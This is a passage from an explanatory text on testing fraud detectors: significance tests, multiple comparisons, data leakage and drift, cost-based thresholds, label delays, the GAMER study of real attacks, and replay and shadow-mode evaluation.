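Keller and colleagues checked the bootstrap on about 800,000 news articles, enough to treat as the whole population. They drew 500 test sets of each size, from 100 to 6,000 articles, and counted how often each significance test found a difference that did not exist. The bootstrap on F1 detected more real differences than McNemar's test on error rates. But it also found nonexistent differences slightly too often, mainly on small test sets and when the two models were very different. A bootstrap interval that barely excludes zero is therefore weak evidence of a real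 difference.

A permutation test estimates how large the difference in F1 would be if the detectors were interchangeable. Yeh (2000), in *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences*, took every item that only one of two systems flagged, assigned it at random to either system, and recalculated the difference. The p-value is the share of these random assignments that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. Yeh tried every possible assignment when there were at most 20 such items, and about a million random assignments when there were more.

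Yeh's example compares the precision of two methods in a language task. One method had 47 correct results and 48 wrong ones, and the other had 25 correct and 14 wrong. The probability of such a difference arising by chance was between 10% and 20% under a test that treated the methods as independent, but below 4% under the permutation test.

This kind of shuffling works for comparing F1 at one level but not for comparing drops, because detectors with clean F1 scores of 0.90 and 0.70 are not interchangeable even if their drops are equal. For drops, the tester can randomly flip the sign of each seed's difference and see how often the mean is at least as far from zero as the observed mean. Five seeds allow only 2⁵ = 32 combinations of signs, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625. The test needs at least six seeds to reach the 5% level.

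All of these tests can miss real differences when frauds are few. Hsu, Liu and Shyr (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis*, simulated two classifiers with F1 scores of 0.615 and 0.720. Their test detected the difference 87% of the time with 100 positives among 250 cases, but only 19% of the time with 20 positives among 1,000 cases. Their method assumes that the two classifiers' decisions are independent, and they warn that it loses power when they are correlated. Two fraud detectors trained on the same data usually miss many of the same frauds, so a paired test is better for comparing them.

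### How often one detector beats the other

Operators cannot tell from a mean difference alone how likely one trained detector is to beat another. Bouthillier and colleagues propose estimating this probability as the share of paired runs in which detector A scores higher than detector B. They call A better if the bootstrap interval for this share lies entirely above 0.5 and extends beyond 0.75. If the paired score differences are normally distributed, a share of 0.75 corresponds to a mean difference of about two thirds of their SD.

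In simulations with 50 splits, this rule had a false alarm rate of about 5% and missed about 30% of the differences that mattered. A rule that required the averages to differ by at least as much as a typical published improvement missed about 90% of them.

The same share can be calculated for drops. In the five-seed example, A wins on every seed by perturbed F1, while B wins on every seed by having the smaller drop. Five runs are too few for this method, because resampling five wins always gives five wins, so the interval has no width. Even eight wins out of ten give an interval of about 0.5 to 1. The share also doesn't reflect the size of the difference, so a lead of 0.001 on every seed counts as a certain win.

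### Seventy-two comparisons

Four detectors form six pairs, so comparing every pair in each of 12 perturbed cells takes 72 tests. At the 5% level, an average of 72 × 0.05 = 3.6 tests will be significant even if the detectors don't differ. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 97.5%.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so only p-values below 0.05/72 = 0.00069 are significant. The Holm–Bonferroni procedure gives the same protection and finds at least as many differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/72, the next with 0.05/71, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. If the three smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.0007 and 0.0009, the first two are significant under Holm–Bonferroni, but only the first is under Bonferroni.

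*Diffusion-augmented contrastive learning for diabetic retinopathy severity classification*, a medical imaging study, uses McNemar's test for accuracy, a paired bootstrap for macro F1, and the Holm–Bonferroni procedure when it compares several models.

Correcting for multiple comparisons requires more seeds. A sign-flip test needs at least 12 seeds to produce a p-value below 0.00069. It is often better to name one or two main comparisons in advance, such as the two leading detectors at the worst outage on record, and present the rest of the grid as exploratory.

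Heidrich and colleagues ran 1,440 McNemar tests on single signals with the full network and did not correct for multiple comparisons. If nothing had differed, about 72 tests would have been significant by chance. They found 628 significant improvements and 101 significant deteriorations, so most of the improvements cannot be due to chance. Individual results are less certain. With proximity signals, the random forest improved significantly on one seed of ten, but ten independent tests would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time even if nothing differed.

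### Does robustness simply follow performance?

If good detectors were always robust, most of these comparisons would be unnecessary. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that language models that perform a task well are also robust on it. They gave nine models 100 questions from each of six data sets. Each question had 24 versions with the same meaning but different details, such as the wording, the number of worked examples or stray characters. They counted a model as robust on a question if all 24 answers agreed.

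Performance explained 92.4% of the variance in this measure. On film reviews, where the models were right 95% to 97% of the time, they answered consistently on 81% to 94% of the questions. If they had made errors at random at the same rate, they would have been consistent on only 33% to 54%. The type of change made little difference. The researchers suggest that robustness may deserve less separate attention.

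There is good reason to doubt that this carries over to fraud detectors, because consistency differs from F1 and almost any fraud detector is consistent. When fraudsters disguised their payments in the running example, 20 of 10,000 decisions changed, so the detector was 99.8% consistent, but its F1 fell by 0.127. A detector that always gives the same output is perfectly consistent. Similarly, in another benchmark that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues analysed, the language model with the lowest score on one set of financial questions (0.04) had the highest robustness of all 14 models (0.63).

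The strong correlation was also measured across easy and hard tasks, whereas a fraud tester compares detectors on the same task. Within one task, the language models could differ widely in consistency. Two versions of the same model scored within a point of each other on a set of yes/no questions, but one was consistent on 78% of them and the other on 56%.

Finally, rewording a question preserves its meaning, while blanking a merchant field or deleting a link destroys information. An attacker also chooses the most harmful change available. The researchers exclude strong attacks and changes of meaning from their conclusions. In the Elliptic results, clean F1 explains only about 29% of the variance in F1 across the seven groups of signals after half the links are removed. The ranking of the models changed with the type of perturbation in the credit default tests, and even with the rules of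 the attack in FraudBench.

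## What can these comparisons show about a detector in use?

In the first results grid, detector A's F1 fell by 0.127 when 30% of the entries were missing. A bank might conclude that an outage of that size would cost it 0.127 of F1 too. That follows only if all of these statements are true:

1. Live payments resemble the test data.
2. Live changes are of the types tested, and the bank knows how often they occur.
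3. The threshold stays the same.
4. The model works alone, without rules, identity checks or human reviewers.
5. Labels are complete and arrive promptly.
6. Fraudsters do not react to the detector.

In a working fraud system, none of them is exactly true, and some of the resulting errors are large.

### Test data that flatter the detector

Sometimes the test data are unrealistic because researchers prepared them badly. Hayat and Magnier (2025), in *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance*, reviewed studies of the European card data and found that several had created artificial frauds before splitting the data into training and test sets. The usual method, SMOTE, places each artificial fraud between two similar real ones. If this happens before the split, the test set contains near-copies of training frauds.

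The test set also ends up with about as many frauds as genuine payments, which alone would raise the running detector's F1 from 0.727 to 0.887. Three studies that made this mistake reported F1 scores between 0.92 and 0.97. Hayat and Magnier made it on purpose with a simple neural network and reached a recall of 99.9%.

A fraud team can measure such errors in its own code. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) pairs every leaky run with a clean run on the same split, so the difference in score comes from the leak alone.

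Even well-prepared data become outdated. In *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) measured how age affects detectors of malicious Android apps. They used 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious. First they ran an ordinary cross-validation, which mixes apps from all five years. Then they trained the detectors on apps from 2014 alone and tested them on each later month without retraining. The yearly figures are areas under the curve of monthly F1 scores.

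| Test | Drebin (linear support vector machine) | DeepDrebin (neural network) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation, all years mixed | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

In the first year, Drebin scored 0.13 lower than in cross-validation, although nobody had perturbed the data. The ranking also depended on the period. An earlier version of the study found the neural network more robust, but over four years the two detectors were about equal.

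Malware may change faster than fraud, so the fall may not be the same size for fraud detectors. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2017), Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues made ten streams of card payments, each joining two non-consecutive months. They measured what share of the cards that investigators checked were fraudulent. From the first month to the second, this share fell by 12.5% for a model retrained daily on delayed labels, and by 7.7% for one that also learned from the investigators' findings.

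*Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) presents six synthetic data sets modelled on real bank account applications. The fraud rate in the real applications varied between 0.85% and 1.5% from month to month, which is enough to move the running detector's F1 between 0.70 and 0.77 even if the detector doesn't change.

Researchers trained 100 versions of a tree model on the first six months of data and tested them on the last two. In one data set, two added features helped identify fraud in one age group during the training months and then stopped helping, as can happen when fraudsters learn what gives them away. Recall was much lower than on a comparable data set where the features kept working. The best models on the basic data set were not always the best on this one.

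### How often do the changes occur?

Suppose fraudsters find a disguise that works well against the running detector. It catches 80 of 100 ordinary frauds but only 20 of 100 disguised ones, with 40 false alarms either way. A robustness table would list two F1 scores, 0.727 and 0.250. The live F1 depends on how many frauds use the disguise. If their share is *a*, the detector catches 80 − 60*a* of every 100 frauds, so

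F1 = 2(80 − 60a) / (220 − 60a)

| Share of frauds disguised | Frauds caught | Live F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 0.727 |
| 5% | 77 | 0.710 |
| 25% | 65 | 0.634 |
| 50% | 50 | 0.526 |
| 100% | 20 | 0.250 |

The same robustness table is therefore compatible with either a negligible or a disastrous loss. To estimate the live score, a tester has to combine the counts rather than average the two F1 scores. When half the frauds use the disguise, averaging would give 0.489 instead of 0.526.

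Which detector is better can also depend on the share of frauds that use the disguise. Another detector with 40 false alarms might catch 70 ordinary frauds and 50 disguised ones. It would have the higher F1 if more than a quarter of the frauds were disguised.

A bank can estimate the rate of data faults fairly easily, because it can count empty merchant fields without knowing which payments are fraudulent. Disguised frauds are harder to count, since a good disguise keeps them from being recorded as fraud. Suppose 20 of 100 frauds are disguised. The detector catches four of those and 64 of the other 80, so only 6% of the frauds it catches are disguised. A bank that estimated the rate of disguise from its alerts would expect an F1 of about 0.71, but the true value is 136 / 208 = 0.654.

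### Moving thresholds and unequal losses

Perturbation tests usually apply one threshold to every payment. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe a system at Amazon in which the threshold depends on the value of the order. Take an order of value *v* with a fraud probability of *s*. Let *m* be the profit margin, *d* the share of the value that a fraud costs, *c* the cost of an investigation, and *f* the cost of annoying an honest customer. On average, passing the order earns

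vm(1 − s) − vds

and investigating it earns

−c − f(1 − s)

Passing is the better choice if *s* is below

t(v) = 1 − (vd − c) / (v(m + d) + f)

With invented values of 0.1 for *m*, 0.9 for *d*, $5 for *c* and $10 for *f*, the threshold is 0.57 for a $20 order, 0.33 for a $50 order and 0.13 for a $500 order. A fault that lowers a fraud's score from 0.40 to 0.20 would change the decision only for the $50 order. A test that used a threshold of 0.30 for every order would count a new miss in all three cases.

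F1 also gives every fraud the same weight. If a disguise lets 20 more frauds through, the running detector's F1 falls by 0.127 whether they are $20 purchases (a $400 loss) or $900 purchases (an $18,000 loss). A tester who knows the amounts should report the value of the missed frauds alongside F1.

### Limited time for alerts

F1 counts every flagged fraud as caught, but investigators can only stop the frauds they check. Under noise on every record, the running detector flags 150 payments, 75 of them frauds. If the investigators have time to check 120 and pick them at random, they find about 60 frauds. If only those 120 payments count as flagged, F1 falls from 0.600 to 0.545. Checking the payments with the highest scores first would probably find more frauds.

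Dal Pozzolo and colleagues assumed, with their industrial partner, that investigators can check at most 100 cards a day. They recommend card precision, the share of checked cards that turn out to be fraudulent. If 40 of the 100 checked cards are fraudulent, card precision is 0.40. If fraudsters used only 50 cards that day, the highest possible card precision was 0.50. Dividing by this maximum gives a normalised score of 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80.

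Alert precision can rank detectors differently from a score over all payments, such as ROC-AUC. A random forest trained only on the investigators' recent findings gave more precise alerts than one trained on a larger set of older labels. But the first forest's ROC-AUC was far lower, because it had learned to tell frauds from other suspicious payments and was poor at ranking ordinary ones.

### The other layers of control

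A live model scores only the payments that the terminal checks and blocking rules let through. Other controls can make up for the model's failure or add to it. Suppose missing merchant data cause the model to miss 20 more frauds. If an identity check stops 15 of them, only five succeed. But if the blocking rules also rely on the merchant field, they fail too, and frauds they used to block now reach the model.

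A tester cannot distinguish these situations by testing the model alone. The tester should also run the perturbed records through the rules and count what the whole system stops. Investigators' responses are harder to simulate. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues point out that investigators may ignore further alerts when too many are false, so a fault that doubles the false alarms could also reduce the number of real frauds they find.

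### Late and missing labels

Unlike a tester, who knows every label in advance, a bank has to wait for labels. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that one bank had blocked only 1% of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day. Blocking most of them took between a week and ten days.

The first labels to arrive are also unrepresentative, because many come from investigators checking the detector's own alerts. Suppose the detector catches 80 of 100 frauds, and by the next day the bank knows about 30 of them, 28 from alerts and two from customers' complaints. Recall appears to be 28 / 30 = 0.93, but the true figure is 0.80. If a data fault makes the detector miss more frauds, the bank may not see the fall in recall until the complaints come in.

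Some cases never get a confirmed label. Banks treat a payment as genuine if nobody disputes it within a set time. Jesus and colleagues note that when a bank rejects an account application, it never learns whether the application was fraudulent. The recorded data therefore depend on what earlier detectors and rules let through.

### Fraudsters who react

A detector can cause some of the changes in the data. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) calls this performative drift, to distinguish it from changes that would happen under any model. Butler and colleagues expect frauds to gather just below the threshold, because fraudsters probe the system until something passes. Their system therefore gives cases near the threshold more weight when it updates. A fixed test set contains frauds committed against an earlier detector, so it cannot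 show how fraudsters would respond to a new one.

A laboratory attack can also overstate how vulnerable a detector is in use. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) lists obstacles that real fraudsters face. Fraudsters have a limited number of cards, they learn late whether a payment raised suspicion, and the detector assesses each card using that card's history. Regular retraining also changes the model while they are studying it.

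### GAMER, a test on real attacks

Tan, Zhao and colleagues, in *Robust Fraud Transaction Detection* (2026), tested a defence on a real wave of attacks against a large online payment company. Their system, GAMER, relies on the fact that some features cost more to fake than others. For example, a new account costs a fraudster about $21, while a six-month-old account costs about $42.

GAMER combines two models. One uses all 302 features. The other receives each feature with a probability of 0.90 if the company's experts rated it hard to fake, 0.85 if they rated it moderate and 0.65 if they rated it easy, so it learns to rely less on the easily faked ones. If the two scores differ by an unusually large amount, GAMER treats this as a sign of a faked feature and follows the second model. It always flags a payment that the first model flags.

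Tan and colleagues trained the models on payments between businesses from 7 October to 26 November 2022 and tested them on payments from 28 November to 28 January 2023. Attacks became much heavier after 1 January and doubled the company's loss rate that month. The labels came from users' complaints.

In its headline result, GAMER raised F1 by an average of 67.5% over the two months, compared with its first model alone. This gain is relative, since adding 0.675 to that model's F1 would give a score above 1. The gain was smaller in the results for the whole period, where F1 rose from 0.534 to 0.666 with LightGBM and from 0.550 to 0.683 with TabNet, a neural network for tabular data. Both gains are about 0.13, or between 24% and 25%.

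The paper does not explain the difference. The larger figure comes from a day-by-day evaluation, so it may be an average of daily percentage gains. If F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.66 on one day and from 0.10 to 0.30 on the next, the average daily gain would be 105%, but mean F1 would rise by only 37%.

Tan and colleagues also compared GAMER with four kinds of adversarial training. The table shows F1 at the smallest and largest attack budgets in a simulation on the IEEE-CIS data, and F1 on the company's real payments.

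| Defence | Simulated, smallest budget | Simulated, largest budget | Real payments (TabNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.741 | 0.419 | 0.550 |
| CW | 0.595 | 0.542 | 0.583 |
| TRADES | 0.587 | 0.562 | 0.537 |
| PGD | 0.593 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| FGSM | 0.510 | 0.464 | 0.516 |
| GAMER | 0.789 | 0.672 | 0.683 |

All four kinds of adversarial training beat the undefended model under the strongest simulated attack, but only CW beat it on the real payments. A company that had looked only at the strongest simulated attack might have installed a defence that lowered its live F1. The simulation used a different data set and kind of neural network, so the results are not strictly comparable. But the mix of attacks is a likely reason for the difference, because the real test included a month with few attacks, and all four defences did worse than the undefended model under the weakest simulated attack.

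In real attacks, fraudsters decide what to change and how often, so the tester doesn't have to. But the tester has no matched baseline, because nobody has an undisguised version of the same frauds. The fall in F1 after 1 January may therefore include the effects of other changes, such as unusual business activity around the Lunar New Year.

There are other reasons for caution:

- The evidence covers one company and one wave of attacks. Tan and colleagues repeated their simulated comparisons 30 times, but report no seeds or SDs for the real payments.
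- The comparison models stayed unchanged for two months. Many operators retrain far more often, which might have recovered part of the loss.
- The training set had two genuine payments for every fraud, while complaints concerned only about 0.2% of real payments. The paper does not state the ratio in the test set. If it was also two to one, flagging everything would have scored 0.50, close to the undefended models.

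The company also put GAMER into use. Tan and colleagues report that it raised fraudsters' estimated costs by about 20% and that daily attack attempts fell by 10% to 20%. Regulatory data indicated that attackers had moved to other payment platforms. Tan and colleagues give few details of how they measured these changes, but a test on a fixed data set could not have shown them.

### What the comparisons do establish

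These comparisons can support several useful conclusions that require fewer assumptions than forecasting live F1. If blanking the merchant field at the level of last year's outage cuts F1 from 0.73 to 0.40, the detector has a weakness worth fixing, even if nobody knows when the next outage will come. Perturbing one feature at a time also shows which inputs the detector depends on most. The operator can then monitor the data feeds that supply those inputs or provide a substitute.

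Comparisons between versions of a detector are even safer, because both versions are tested under the same artificial conditions. Suppose a new version raises the baseline F1 from 0.73 to 0.74, but noise in the transaction amounts now lowers F1 by 0.20 instead of 0.05. The new version is less robust to this noise, and the developers can look for the cause before release.

A bad result can also justify rejecting a candidate detector. If the detector flags nothing at a fault level that live data have already reached, the bank can reject it without an exact forecast of its performance. A good result is weaker evidence because it covers only the changes someone thought to test.

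### Tests closer to live use

A time-ordered replay removes several of the false assumptions at once. It imitates what the operator would have known each day:

1. Choose a starting date and train only on payments whose labels had arrived by then.
2. Score the next day's payments and alert as many cards as the investigators can check.
3. Reveal the labels of the checked cards at once, and the others after a realistic delay.
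4. Retrain on the operator's normal schedule and move on to the next day.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues ran such a replay on more than 75 million card payments, with label delays of 7 and 15 days. They removed the card number from the features because the model could otherwise have learned to recognise cards with earlier frauds, which a real bank would already have blocked. Kan and colleagues add that both classes must come from the same period and that the test set must have a realistic prevalence.

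A tester can also perturb one week of the replay. The result then reflects how long the detector takes to recover and any harm from retraining on the damaged records.

Backtests on known attack waves work like the GAMER study. The tester trains each detector on data from before the wave, runs it through the wave, and reports results for the quiet and heavy periods separately. Testing on several waves is much better than testing on one. The confirmed frauds also show which fields the attackers changed and by how much, which helps the tester set levels for later perturbation tests.

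In what is often called shadow mode, a new model runs beside the live one but blocks nothing. This exposes it to real data faults and delays without affecting customers. However, investigators check the live model's alerts, so those that only the new model raises get no quick label. If each model raises 120 alerts and they agree on 80, that applies to 40 of the new model's alerts. Sending a random sample of those 40 to the investigators gives a fairer comparison. Because the new model blocks nothing, shadow mode also can't show how fraudsters would react to it.

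In authorised adversarial testing, a team tries, with the bank's permission, to get payments past the live system. Tan and colleagues' simulations included an attack that could query the detector 1,000 times. A team with 20 test cards, ordinary card histories and no immediate feedback would give a more realistic success rate. The bank has to agree on limits beforehand and keep the test payments out of later training data, where they could be mislabelled as genuine.

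A bank can see how real fraudsters react to the new detector only once the detector starts blocking payments. To limit the risk, the bank can first use it on a small, randomly chosen share of accounts. Fraudsters may then move to accounts that the old detector still protects, much as GAMER's attackers moved to other platforms. The new detector would then appear to prevent more fraud than it would if it covered every account.
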